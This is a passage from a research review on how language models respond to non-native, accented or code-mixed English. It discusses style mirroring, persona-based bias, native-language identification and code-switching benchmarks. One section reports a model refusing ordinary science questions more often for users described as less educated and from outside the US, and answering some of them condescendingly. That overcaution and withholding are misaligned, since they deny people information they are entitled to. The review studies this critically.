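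FABLE also covers only the first answer, though a user can often get a better answer by asking for changes. Zhou and colleagues reply that the extra time and effort are themselves a disadvantage. The study included no version of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, so it doesn't show how much the quality of those assistants' answers depends on the user's fluency.

### Style mirroring

Someone who asks in weak English for help with an email usually wants the email in good English. If the model imitated the writer's style, the draft would have the same weaknesses as the request.

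Zhou and colleagues looked for this mirroring in two ways. They ran a grammar checker on answers from the 34 models and found no consistent increase in errors when prompts were less fluent. They then scored answers from three models (Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B) on the five-part scale. Prompts with weaker Content, Organization and Vocabulary tended to get answers that were weaker on the same dimensions. This second analysis did not adjust for task type or text length. A detailed request for a formal essay may be better organised than a request for a quick message, and its answer would be too, even if the model did not imitate the prompt.

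People adapt to each other's style in conversation, mostly without noticing. In *Language Style Matching in Large Language Models*, Durandard, Dhawan and Poibeau (2025) tested whether models do the same. They compared how often two texts use function words such as pronouns and articles. For each class of words, the score is 1 − |a − b| / (a + b), where a and b are the shares of that class in the two texts. If pronouns make up 8% of the user's words and 4% of the reply's, the score is 1 − 4/12, or about 0.67. Equal shares give a score of 1. The models scored near or below the lower end of the range for human conversations.

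Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, had 16 Gemma and Llama models replace one speaker's lines in existing conversations. The models often mirrored the previous line more closely than the human speaker had, especially in length and repeated words. Instruction-tuned models generally mirrored less than those without instruction tuning.

Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, studied real ChatGPT conversations in eight languages, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The study measured how much more likely a message was to contain a type of word when the message before it did. In English, the average increase for function words was 6.8 percentage points in ChatGPT's replies and 3.5 in users' messages. For common nouns, it was 44.2 and 14.1 points, though some of that could come from staying on topic. The measure can detect a model responding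 to a user's choices even when the reply's overall style is quite different, which may be why the result seems to contradict Durandard and colleagues'.

A model's training may explain why it picks up some features of a prompt and ignores others. In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote matching requests in standard, informal and formal English and in several regional and ethnic varieties. They then followed ten series of open models through the stages of training. On their scale, 0 means the replies to two versions of a request don't differ, and 1 means the replies differ as much as the requests do.

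In OLMo-2-7B, the score for informal style fell from 0.413 at the start to 0.009 after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The score for formal style was still 0.141 after that training. The model hardly ever replied in African American English unless the researchers asked it to. When they did, it used the dialect's features at over half their natural rate.

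African American English has its own rules and isn't learner English, so Kou and colleagues' results apply only indirectly here. But a model that has learned to reply in standard English is also unlikely to leave out articles because a learner does. It could still write more formally for people who write formally, which would fit Zhou and colleagues' results.

There is also some evidence of mirroring in a commercial assistant. For *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) had Claude estimate how many years of education a reader would need to understand the prompts and replies in a million of its conversations from November 2025. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.925 across 117 countries. They conclude that Claude tends to give sophisticated answers only to sophisticated prompts. But people in some countries may ask more technical questions, which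 need more technical answers.

In *It's How You Ask* (2026), Van Koevering and Field tested the effect of wording while keeping the task the same. They collected 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 write two versions of each: a direct one, and one with features that earlier research associates with women's writing, such as "maybe", "isn't it?" and "we". The four models they tested generally gave plainer and less formal answers to the less direct version.

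Mirroring of the prompt explains only part of this. Van Koevering and Field found that properties of the prompt, such as length and readability, explained at most 34% of the variation in the same properties of GPT-4's answers. The less direct prompts also contained many more polite expressions, but the answers to them were no more polite. Some of the plainer language may come from remarks that GPT-4 adds around the draft, since a request that began "Let's compose an email together" got a friendly offer of help before the email.

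### When mirroring helps and when it harms

Plain language is often an advantage. If the tenant asks what a clause in the tenancy agreement means, an answer in simple English may be easier to understand. But in a letter to the landlord, a narrow vocabulary or loose structure could make the tenant's case less convincing. An assistant should therefore tailor explanations to the user and drafts to their recipient. Kou and colleagues' results suggest that models can write in styles they don't use by default, so naming the style in the request may help.

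Asking an assistant to polish a text can erase the writer's own style. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that edits by language models changed the meaning of texts more than the writers' own revisions did. People who relied heavily on the models also felt the result was less in their own voice.

In *The Cost of Perfect English*, Liu and Zhu (2026) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen-2.5-Max polish 106 essays by Chinese university students with upper-intermediate English. The models corrected the errors and kept the main arguments. But they cut words that involve the reader, such as "we" and "you", from 17.2 per 1,000 words to between 1.9 and 4.6, depending on the model.

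Some of that change is due to the instructions, which called for a comprehensive polish to the standard of "elite American/British academic discourse", where such words are used sparingly. A student who wants to keep a more personal tone could ask the assistant to correct only the errors, but Liu and Zhu did not test whether the models would then leave the rest unchanged.

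## How a user's apparent background affects answers

A model can understand a request correctly and still answer it differently because of what it assumes about the writer. To isolate this effect, researchers keep the question the same and change only what they tell the model about the person asking. Simulated errors can't show how often the effect occurs, because they change both the wording and the impression the writer makes. Prompts from real speakers can't separate the effects of wording and impression either, but they show how large the combined effect is.

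### Prompts from native and non-native speakers

For *Native Design Bias*, Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2025) collected prompts from 124 people. Each person saw a task with part of the prompt missing, along with the answer the model was supposed to give, and wrote the missing part. For example, if the task was to rate a food review and the target was 4 out of 5, they wrote a review that deserved a 4. The researchers kept 12,519 pieces of writing after discarding unusable entries.

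They divided the writers into three groups: Western native speakers, who had learned English from native speakers from countries such as Britain or the US, non-Western native speakers, and non-native speakers. They then ran the prompts on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Sonnet and Qwen1.5 7B, all from May 2024 or earlier. These are the average accuracies on the classification tasks:

| Writers | Questions with a fixed answer | Review ratings |
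|---|---|---|
| Western native | 86.6% | 73.7% |
| Non-Western native | 84.9% | 79.9% |
| Non-native | 85.2% | 80.4% |

On questions with a fixed answer, models scored only 1.4 points higher for Western native speakers than for non-native speakers. Each batch of examples had between two and five Western native writers, so the habits of a few people could account for a gap of that size. Models did slightly worse for non-Western native speakers than for non-native speakers, which suggests that having English as a first language isn't what matters most. Both GPT models did better for Western than for non-Western native speakers, while the Claude and Qwen models showed little difference between the two.

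The order reversed for reviews because the models often rated Western native speakers' reviews too highly. About 70% of GPT-4o's wrong ratings for this group were too high, compared with about half for the other groups. Reusens and colleagues attribute this to cultural differences, as one person may write "great" where another would write "fine".

The groups differed little on the four generation tasks, such as writing a news article from a summary. This seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' finding that less fluent prompts get worse answers. The writers' strong English may explain much of the difference. Of the 86 non-native writers, 72 rated their English C1 or C2, the top two of the six levels on the European scale, while the simulated prompts in other studies went down to beginner's English. Among Reusens and colleagues' non-native writers, those with better English got more accurate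 answers on the classification tasks. The scoring may also matter, because their LLM judge appears to have compared each answer with the text the writer supplied, so it couldn't detect any meaning the writer had failed to express.

### "People can't be eaten"

One of the fixed-answer tasks presents an absurd statement, such as "We eat many people", and asks which of three reasons best explains why it makes no sense. Participants wrote the reasons themselves and had to make option C the right answer. For C, a native speaker wrote that humans don't eat other humans because that would be cannibalism, and GPT-4o chose that option. A non-native speaker's three reasons were that nobody is hungry (A), "People can't be eaten" (B), and that it is a crime to eat people (C).

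GPT-4o chose B, which counted as an error. Reusens and colleagues explain that B is a direct translation from the writer's first language and that the writer meant the same thing as one of the native speaker's wrong options, "It is physically impossible to eat people."

In English, though, "can't" can also mean "mustn't". With that meaning, B is a reasonable answer and arguably better than C. Many native speakers might therefore choose it too. GPT-4o may have read the English correctly and still missed what the writer meant.

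Reusens and colleagues found more errors in which less fluent phrasing made a wrong option look plausible. They take this as evidence that the models are biased towards native speakers, but the cause could equally be that the phrasing changed the prompts' meaning. Giving the same prompts to human readers could show which explanation is right. If they chose B as often as GPT-4o did, the wording would be responsible, and training a model to treat all users alike wouldn't fix the problem.

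### Telling the model that the writer is non-native

Reusens and colleagues also ran the prompts with the added instruction "Respond as if you are interacting with a non-native English speaker", and again with "native" in place of "non-native". They tried both versions with every group, so the description was sometimes false.

On the fixed-answer questions, accuracy was lower when the instruction described the writer as "non-native", even if the writer was a native speaker. The prompts hadn't changed, so their wording can't explain the drop. Review ratings and generated texts changed much less.

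But the models may have understood the questions just as well. Claude 3 Sonnet, which had by far the largest drop, answered 668 prompts in Spanish and 25 in French, regardless of the writer's first language. Claude 3 Haiku tended to explain why one option was better than another, and any reply that mentioned both options was scored as wrong. GPT-3.5 sometimes repeated the instructions instead of answering.

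Some of these replies might have suited a non-native reader. The models had instructions to adapt their replies, and explaining an answer is a sensible way to do that. Replying in Spanish to someone who may not speak it is much harder to defend.

### Biographies before the question

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara put a short biography of the user before each multiple-choice question. They used 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and 1,000 from SciQ, a set of science exam questions. They tested early 2024 versions of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B.

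For one experiment, they wrote biographies that differed in education and country but kept the language and hobbies as similar as possible. These are the percentages of SciQ questions that each model answered correctly:

| Biography | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6 | 96.2 | 88.7 |
| Highly educated American | 94.1 | 95.4 | 67.4 |
| Highly educated Iranian | 94.8 | 96.0 | 77.0 |
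| Less educated American | 91.7 | 96.2 | 74.3 |
| Less educated Iranian | 69.3 | 95.4 | 66.0 |

Claude's score fell by less than one point for the highly educated Iranian and about four for the less educated American, but by 26 for the less educated Iranian. The exact size of the drop depends on the biography used. With a different set of biographies, Claude got about 80% right for less educated Iranians and 84% for less educated Chinese users.

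The other two models didn't follow this pattern. None of GPT-4's changes in the table is statistically significant. With the other set of less educated biographies, it lost two or three points on SciQ, but about as many for Americans as for Iranians. Llama 3 did much worse on SciQ with any biography, including the highly educated American's, so the extra text itself may have lowered its score. On TruthfulQA, it did better with a biography, and its score rose from 44.1% to 50.1% for the less educated Iranian.

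In a separate comparison of native and non-native users, all three models were less accurate on TruthfulQA for the non-native users. But the non-native users' biographies were written in imitation broken English. In one, a man called Alexei says, "I come from small village in Russia, not much school there". GPT-4 wrote these biographies when asked for someone who "speaks poor English", and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that language models tend to caricature the people they imitate. The questions stayed in standard English, but the comparison still doesn't separate the effect of the biographies' content from the effect of their broken English.

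### Refusals and condescending replies

Claude refused 10.9% of the questions for less educated users from outside the US, compared with 3.61% with no biography and 3.01% for less educated Americans. A refusal here is any reply that doesn't choose one of the options. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused less than 2% of questions for every type of user with a biography. These refusals came from the models' own replies. A later section covers blocks by separate safety filters.

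Claude refused some questions on sensitive topics, such as nuclear power, weapons and drugs, but answered the same questions for other users. It also refused some questions about anatomy and women's health. When asked on what day of the menstrual cycle ovulation usually occurs, Claude objected that the question had nothing to do with fishing, old cars or life in a Russian village.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.74% of those to less educated users, compared with less than 1% of those to highly educated users. Some replies imitated broken English, including one that called the user "my friend" and said that the water cycle "never end".

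In some of these replies, Claude seems to be playing the person in the biography. When asked about investing, it answered that people "in my village" don't worry about such complicated money matters. When asked about amniotic eggs, it claimed to have had a mostly practical education. The prompt was a first-person biography followed directly by a question, with no explanation of what the biography was for. Claude may have treated it as a character to play, and a character with little schooling wouldn't know the answer.

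Role-play can't explain all of these replies. The one about ovulation was addressed to the user, and in many others Claude declined to answer because of the background the user had shared, saying it didn't want to mislead them. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may teach models to withhold information from people who seem less able to check it, but they did not test this explanation.

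Few people introduce themselves this way before asking a science question. The experiment shows that a stated background could strongly affect one model from 2024, but not how that model, or a current one, would respond to someone who writes in imperfect English without stating a background.

### User profiles in newer models

The closest comparison on newer models concerns wealth and social position rather than language. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models a user profile as stored memory and asked which emotion a person would most likely feel in each of 33 situations. The person in each situation was not the user, so the profile should not have affected the answer. Each profile had an advantaged version, with money and useful connections, and a disadvantaged one.

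Adding profiles significantly changed the accuracy of 11 of the 15 models, usually for the worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 90.9% to 80.1% with advantaged profiles and 77.4% with disadvantaged ones, so having a profile at all mattered more than what it contained. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 84.8% to 81.6% with advantaged profiles and 76.6% with disadvantaged ones. But GPT-OSS 20B improved with either kind of profile, and Qwen2.5 7B did better with disadvantaged profiles than with advantaged ones.

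The effect of a profile may also be a poor guide to the effect of non-native writing. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) indicated a user's race and gender to GPT-5.2 and two small open models through a first name, an explicit description, an earlier conversation or, for race, a dialect. They then measured how each cue shifted the models' advice on health, pay and law.

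The shifts in answers were almost the same for Black and White users identified by the same kind of cue (a correlation of 0.98), but the correlation was only 0.66 for users of the same race identified by different kinds of cue. Dialect correlated least with the other cues, at 0.49. The study covers only race and gender in the US, but it is a good reason not to substitute the statement "this user is a non-native speaker" for a prompt that a non-native speaker wrote.

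### What a model can infer from writing

A model may be able to guess where a writer comes from without being told. In 2023, Zhang and Salle reported in *Native Language Identification with Large Language Models* that GPT-4 could identify the first language of people writing English exam essays with 91.7% accuracy, without any training examples.

Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring L1 Backgrounds from L2 English with LLM Token Probabilities*, got 96.0% on a similar set of exam essays and 92.0% on a newer set, using Llama 3.1 70B and nine possible first languages. They didn't rely on asking the model to name the language. Instead, they put a sentence before the essay saying that a learner with a particular first language had written it, and measured how probable the model found each token that followed:

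score(language) = sum of log p(token | language, earlier tokens)

They did this for all nine languages and chose the one with the highest score. Speakers of several languages write "I am waiting since two months", so that phrase alone wouldn't identify the tenant as a Spanish speaker, but over a whole essay, many small differences in probability add up.

The essays in the two sets averaged 348 and 193 words, and accuracy often rose sharply between 50 and 150 words. Many chat messages are shorter than that. The method also assumes that the writer is a learner whose first language is one of the nine. It worked better than asking the model directly, so the results show that the model has the relevant information, but not that it uses it in ordinary conversation.

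Correcting the grammar wouldn't do much to hide a writer's first language. In *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (2026), the same team found that models could still identify first languages accurately after minimal corrections. Accuracy dropped sharply only when the editing paraphrased the text or made it more fluent.

Telling native from non-native writers may be harder. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, asked GPT-4o to do this with essays by American school students, and it was right about 82% of the time on average. Native speakers wrote 90% of the essays, so guessing "native" every time would have done better. But on the one topic with many non-native writers, GPT-4o got 86% right, compared with 75% for always guessing "native".

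### Do these inferences change the answer?

Yang and colleagues also had GPT-4o mark the essays in separate sessions. When it had correctly identified the writers' language background, its marks differed more from those of human markers for non-native students than for native ones. This gap did not appear when it had been wrong or unsure. Recognising a non-native writer may have affected the marking, but the essays with the clearest signs of a second language are the easiest to identify and may also be the hardest to mark accurately, whatever the model assumes about the student.

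More direct evidence comes from other kinds of background. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) gave five small open models pairs of conversations that differed only in hints about the user's race, gender or age, such as a holiday or a slang term. Each conversation ended with a request for five films. They then compared the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text.

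Where the hints clearly changed the film recommendations, larger differences in activations generally went with larger changes in the films. In some models, removing that difference while the model wrote its answer also reduced the hints' effect, often more than telling the model to ignore demographics did. This suggests that the hints changed the answers through a signal inside the model. Asking a model whether it has adapted its answer may not reveal this. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) cites research in which models didn't acknowledge adapting their answers.

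GPT-4o had written those conversations and put a hint in every message from the user. Hints in real conversations are less obvious. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used more than 34,000 real conversations from people who had reported details such as their age, education or level of English. They added the same questions about health, law, politics, benefits and pay to each conversation and compared the answers of three open models, the newest of which was Qwen3.6 27B. The approach came from *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025), which had found differences between groups but mostly reported only the direction of those differences.

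The differences were small. Even between the groups that differed most, the models gave different answers to at most two of 50 yes-or-no questions. Recommended salaries differed by $342 on average where the difference was significant, but by up to $20,000 between individual conversations. English proficiency was among the traits that mattered least.

The topic of the conversation mattered more than any user trait. For example, people who had been discussing pets were more likely to be advised to see a doctor. Users in Europe and the Americas talked about pets more often, so they got this advice more often. Groups can therefore receive different advice even if the model infers nothing about who they are.

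Neplenbroek and colleagues also asked a larger model, Kimi K2.6, to guess the users' backgrounds. It did better than always choosing the most common answer on only two of seven traits. One was English proficiency, where it scored 70.4 against 58.9. So the model could partly detect users' level of English, even though that level made little difference to the advice from the other three models.

This study is the best evidence so far that a user's background has only a small effect on answers in ordinary use. But comparing answers such as "yes" or a salary figure can't show whether an explanation was less detailed or more condescending. The added questions were also in standard English, so the study doesn't cover users who ask the important question itself in learner English.

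### Background in stored memory

An assistant with a memory can also carry details about a user from one conversation to the next. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined 7,051 updates to ChatGPT's stored memories of users and found that ChatGPT had made 95.36% of them without a command from the user.

According to *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), ChatGPT isn't supposed to store sensitive information, such as race, religion or health, unless the user asks it to. Language background isn't among the examples, so a note that the tenant is learning English might be allowed. Users can review, change and delete what ChatGPT has stored, but even if the tenant deleted the note, their next message could still suggest that they're learning English.

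## How models understand sentences that mix languages

A message that mixes two languages can be free of mistakes and still get a worse answer than the same message in English. Some of the loss may come from the mixing, and the rest from the model being weaker in the other language. Comparing the mixed message only with the English version can't separate the two causes.

### Measuring how mixed a sentence is

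Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?*, use two common measures, the Code-Mixing Index (CMI) and the Switch-Point Fraction (SPF):

CMI = (N − m + P) / N

SPF = P / (N − 1)

N is the number of words, and m is the number of words in whichever language has the most. P is the number of switch points, where two neighbouring words belong to different languages. A sentence of N words has N − 1 gaps between words, so the SPF is the share of gaps at which the language changes.

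In the made-up Hindi-English message "Mujhe kal tak ye report submit karni hai please help" ("I have to submit this report by tomorrow, please help"), six of the ten words are Hindi, and the language changes before "report", "karni" and "please". The CMI is (10 − 6 + 3) / 10 = 0.7, and the SPF is 3 / 9, or about 0.33.

The CMI adds the number of switch points per word to the share of words from the second language, which is 0.4 here, so it can exceed 1. Ten words alternating between two languages would score (10 − 5 + 9) / 10 = 1.4. Other versions weight the two parts differently. The Hindi message would score 0.35 if each part had half weight, and 0.4 if switch points were ignored. Das, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *Indi-RomCoM*, use the same name for the proportion of English words they replaced. CMI figures from different papers are therefore comparable only if the formulas match.

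Both measures also depend on how software labels each word. Hindi speakers often use the word "report", and if the software labels it as Hindi, the message's CMI drops to 0.6. Neither measure shows whether a bilingual person would write the sentence. Mazumder and Anil (2026) conclude in their survey *A Two-Way Street* that researchers still have no reliable score for filtering out poor mixed sentences.

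### Two rules for natural mixing

Researchers who want to compare the same question in several language mixtures usually have to generate the mixed versions. Many rely on two theories about where bilinguals switch languages.

The Equivalence Constraint is the proposal that people switch languages only where the two word orders match. "El landlord" is fine because Spanish and English both put the article before the noun. But English puts "white" before "house" and Spanish puts *blanca* after *casa*, so the constraint rules out both "the white casa" and "la casa white".

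Under the Matrix Language Frame model, the grammar comes from the matrix language, and any words or phrases from the embedded language must make sense by themselves. In the message about the report, Hindi is the matrix language. The verb comes after its object, and *karni*, a form of "to do", turns "submit" into a Hindi verb. In English, "submit" would come before "this report", so a strict reading of the Equivalence Constraint would exclude this ordinary sentence, while the Matrix Language Frame model allows it.

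These rules can still produce useful text. Mazumder and Anil describe a 2018 experiment in which training a language model on sentences generated by rules before real ones helped about as much as doubling the amount of real mixed-language text.

### Foreign words in English and English words in other languages

In *Lost in the Mix*, Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested eight open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on reading comprehension, exam questions and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet replace nouns in the English text with nouns from an Arabic, Chinese, French or German translation, and told it to follow both constraints. They also put English nouns into text in the other four languages.

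Foreign nouns lowered Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on English text from 0.70 to 0.66 or 0.67, depending on the language. English nouns, by contrast, raised Mistral 7B's accuracy on Arabic text from 0.35 to 0.48. Mohamed and colleagues describe this as a paradox, but it looks less strange when the results for all four kinds of text are side by side:

| Model | English | English with Arabic nouns | Arabic with English nouns | Arabic |
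|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.35 |

All eight models did worse on both kinds of mixed sentence than on pure English, but better than on pure Arabic. The models are weaker in Arabic, so an Arabic noun makes an English sentence harder for them, and an English noun makes an Arabic sentence easier. Whether mixing seems to hurt or help therefore depends on which pure language the mixed sentences are compared with.

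This doesn't explain the results for languages in which the models are strong. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.68 in French and 0.70 in English, but only 0.67 on English with French nouns. Qwen 2.5 72B scored 0.68 in French, 0.69 in English and 0.65 on the mixture. The mixing itself seems to have lowered scores slightly, since both models did better in either language alone. Yet neither model scored lower when French or German text contained English nouns.

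Mixing languages can hurt a model's answers far less than switching from English to a weaker language does. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) measured how often models gave faithful answers, meaning ones without hallucinations. Llama 3.1 did so 86.4% of the time in English, 24.2% in Hindi and 24.4% in mixed Hindi and English. Comparing only the English and mixed results would make mixing look responsible for a drop that also occurs in plain Hindi.

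### Why random switching did no more damage

Mohamed and colleagues expected models to do worse when switches between languages ignored grammar. To test this, they replaced about 20% of the English words at random instead of choosing nouns. Most models lost about as much accuracy as they had with nouns, and Llama 3.1 70B lost slightly less, scoring 0.67 or 0.68.

They conclude that models have trouble with any disruption to English sentences, not just with unfamiliar ways of mixing. But the two versions differ in which words they replace. Nouns carry much of the meaning of a question, while a random selection includes words such as "the" and "of", which a model can often do without. Random switching may damage the grammar more and the meaning less, and these effects could roughly cancel out. A fairer test would replace the same nouns in both versions and break the grammar in only one.

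Adding more languages didn't consistently lower scores further. On exam questions, Llama 3.1 70B's score fell from 0.77 in English to between 0.70 and 0.72 with nouns from two other languages, and to 0.70 with nouns from four.

### Factual questions in 16 mixed versions

Winata and colleagues built a larger test, CodeMixQA, from 1,000 difficult factual questions in English. They used GPT-5.2 to mix each question separately with 12 other languages, including Spanish, Japanese and Toba Batak, a language of Indonesia. The Bengali, Hindi, Marathi and Urdu mixtures come in both native script and Latin letters, which makes 16 variants. Each variant has one version with random switches, one where GPT-5.2 was free to choose switches that sounded natural, one with English grammar and one with the other language's grammar.

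GPT-4.1 scored 40.1 on the English questions and averaged 36.8 on the mixed ones, measured by F1, which rates correctness out of 100. The other ten models, all open-weight, scored lower in English. GPT-OSS 20B's score fell by about a quarter on the mixed questions, from 22.3 to 16.5. Qwen3 4B stayed at 8.4, but it could answer so few of the questions in English that its score could not have fallen much.

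The paper gives an average loss of about 11% but doesn't show the calculation. Averaging each model's percentage loss gives 11.8%. Comparing the average English score (16.9) with the average mixed score (14.6) gives 13.5%, because this method gives more weight to models with higher scores. The average difference is only 2.3 points on the 100-point scale.

Writing the text in Latin letters had no consistent effect on scores. In the Bengali mixture, GPT-OSS 20B fell from 17.7 in native script to 11.8 in Latin letters, but Gemma 3 12B rose from 7.4 to 9.7. GPT-4.1 scored about the same in both scripts. This differs from Khullar and colleagues' finding that romanised medical questions got worse answers. GPT-5.2 wrote the romanised text here, and the spelling may be more regular than when people type on a phone.

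Winata and colleagues also found that the reasoning some models write before answering was consistently in English, even when most of the question was in another language. They had GPT-OSS 120B look for problems in Qwen3 30B's reasoning, and it found more for mixed-language questions than for English ones. The most common were unsupported claims, illogical leaps and ambiguous facts.

It found fewer reasoning problems when the mixed questions were in Latin letters, but Qwen3 30B scored lower on those questions than in native script for Bengali, Marathi and Urdu, and about the same for Hindi. The number of reasoning problems is therefore a poor guide to whether the answer is right. Some of these problems may also come from guessing at obscure facts rather than from misunderstanding the question.

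### Natural questions and easy questions

Native speakers rated how natural the generated questions were, from 1 to 5. Questions with the other language's grammar averaged 3.88, compared with 2.99 for questions with English grammar. The models did slightly better on the less natural English-grammar questions, averaging an F1 of 14.9 against 14.4.

The difference in ratings is large, although most languages had only one or two raters. Models' scores differ only slightly, and there are exceptions. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, scored 17.7 with the other language's grammar and 16.4 with English grammar. The Spanish ratings depended less on how much English a question contained than on whether the whole clause followed one grammar. Raters gave low ratings to phrases like "Contra quién did", which begins a question in Spanish and continues it with English grammar.

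Winata and colleagues also report that models performed better on more densely mixed text, but this may be because that text contained more English. Korean questions had an average code-mixing index (CMI) of 0.60 with English grammar but 0.25 with Korean grammar, and the second group was mostly Korean. Some of the Japanese questions contained no English at all, only loanwords in Japanese script.

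In *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026) added a comparison that Winata and colleagues had left out: the same questions entirely in the other language. They tested ten open models in nine languages. Their F1 counts words shared with the correct answer, and these are the average scores:

| Question | F1 |
|---|---|
| English | 14.8 |
| Mixed, English grammar | 11.3 |
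| Mixed, other language's grammar | 8.7 |
| Other language only | 6.7 |

On average, scores on mixed questions again fell between scores on questions in the two pure languages. But three of the ten models, all from the Qwen family, did better on questions entirely in the other language than on mixed questions with that language's grammar. This is further evidence that mixing languages can itself lower scores.

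### Grammar or vocabulary?

To look for an explanation, Park and colleagues compared the models' activations for each mixed question with those for its English version and its version in the other language. They subtracted the second similarity from the first, so a positive result means the mixed question is closer to English. The average was +0.25 when the mixed questions used English grammar and −0.32 when they used the other language's grammar.

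Questions with English grammar also contained more English words, which could have produced this difference, but it remained when the researchers used only questions with 40% to 60% English tokens. In another check, they kept the words the same and changed only their order. The language of the words then determined whether the result was positive or negative, and the grammar affected only its size.

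They then pushed the activations towards English while the model read the question. This raised Qwen3 30B's average score on mixed questions from 6.8 to 8.8. But using English activations from an unrelated question raised it to 8.7, and pushing in a random direction raised it to 8.2. Most of the gain therefore did not come from the English words in the question, so the experiment is only weak evidence that distance from English causes the wrong answers.

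When a sentence mixes English with another language, the language of its content words may matter more than the language of its grammar. In *Evaluating Cross-lingual Knowledge Consistency in Code-Mixed vis-a-vis Indian Languages using IndicKLAR*, Mazumder, Pathak and colleagues (2026) wrote factual questions in 11 Indian languages and in mixtures that kept the Indian grammar but used English content words. Accuracy was up to 0.50 lower than in English on the Indian-language questions, but within about 0.05 of English on the mixtures. Putting the Indian-language questions into Latin letters helped much less, so the benefit came mainly from the English words and not from the alphabet.

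The models were small, with up to about 14 billion parameters, and each question came after three worked examples in English. Even so, the result suggests that Hindi speakers may make a question easier for a model by using English for the key terms, and harder by replacing those terms with Hindi words to avoid mixing.

### Instructions and training on mixed text

A developer could tell the model to expect two languages. Mohamed and colleagues added an instruction that began "You are an expert in understanding code-switched text" and named the languages. Qwen 2.5 72B's score on the mixed English questions rose from about 0.65 to between 0.70 and 0.72. But Llama 3.1 70B's score fell from 0.67 to 0.50 on English with Chinese nouns, and also fell with the other three languages.

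Qwen's new score was higher than the 0.69 it got on plain English, which suggests that the instruction helped with more than the language mixing. It also included a direction to choose the best answer from the options, which the plain English test lacked. A better test would add the same instruction to both the mixed-language and plain English prompts.

Das and colleagues found that giving models three worked examples of mixed-language questions and answers raised their accuracy by 7–8%, mostly because the models followed the expected answer format more often. The accuracy gap between English and mixed-language text hardly changed.

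Training gave steadier results. Mohamed and colleagues used about 14,600 examples based on TED talks to train Llama 3.1 8B to combine an English sentence and its translation into a single mixed-language sentence. Before training, the model scored 0.59 on plain English and 0.48 on English with Arabic nouns. Training recovered 4 of the 11 points lost with Arabic nouns and 3 of the 7 lost with French nouns. The model was trained to write mixed sentences rather than answer questions about them, so some of what it learned seems to have carried over to reading. But the researchers compared the trained model only with the original, and training on the same talks without mixing might also have helped.

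These figures are from the 2025 preprint. In the abstract of the conference version, published in July 2026, Mohamed and colleagues report the same pattern, with inconsistent effects from prompting and "modest but reliable gains" from fine-tuning.

Training on mixed text can also help with questions in a single language. *From Unverifiable Domain Text to Cross-Lingual RLVR via Code-Switched Task Synthesis* (2026) reports that small models trained on tasks mixing Korean and English became better at translating Korean questions and kept more of their English accuracy on Korean tests.

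Training on mixed-language text doesn't help every pair of languages. *Introducing Code-Switched Contexts to Cognitively-Inspired Bilingual Model Training* (2026) trained small models on two languages and some text that mixed them. Performance on later tasks improved in both English and Dutch, but the English–Chinese models learned less about Chinese grammar than models trained without mixed text. Few researchers check for this kind of harm, according to Mazumder and Anil. A developer who trains a model on mixed Chinese and English should therefore test it again on text that is only in Chinese.

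### Do stronger models lose less?

In the studies above, most models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer results don't settle whether the gap is closing.

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences* (Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell satirical from factual news sentences in Romanian after a program had mixed in English, French, German or Italian. Older open models scored between 37% and 55%. The newer Gemma 4 31B scored 68.1%, close to GPT-5 mini's 69.5%. Newer models are clearly better at reading these mixed sentences, but their higher scores don't show how much the mixing still lowers their accuracy.

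Das and colleagues measured the loss and found little sign that it is shrinking in newer models. They wrote tasks such as maths problems and sentiment analysis in English mixed with romanised Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati or Tamil. At the heaviest level of mixing, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 68.7% to 61.2%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash from 61.4% to 54.1%. The much older GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 8.0 points, only slightly more than either.

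These figures may be unreliable. Three models have identical results at every level of mixing, which looks like a copying error. Some of the romanised Tamil is also unlike anything a Tamil speaker would type, such as "ghelvi" for *kelvi*, the word for "question". These spellings could make the loss look larger than it would be with real messages.

Das and colleagues also compared their mixtures with English alone, so the drops in performance include the effect of any weakness in the Indian languages. Models did best with Hindi and worst with Gujarati, which has much less text online. Newer models may handle switches between languages well but still be weaker in one of the languages.

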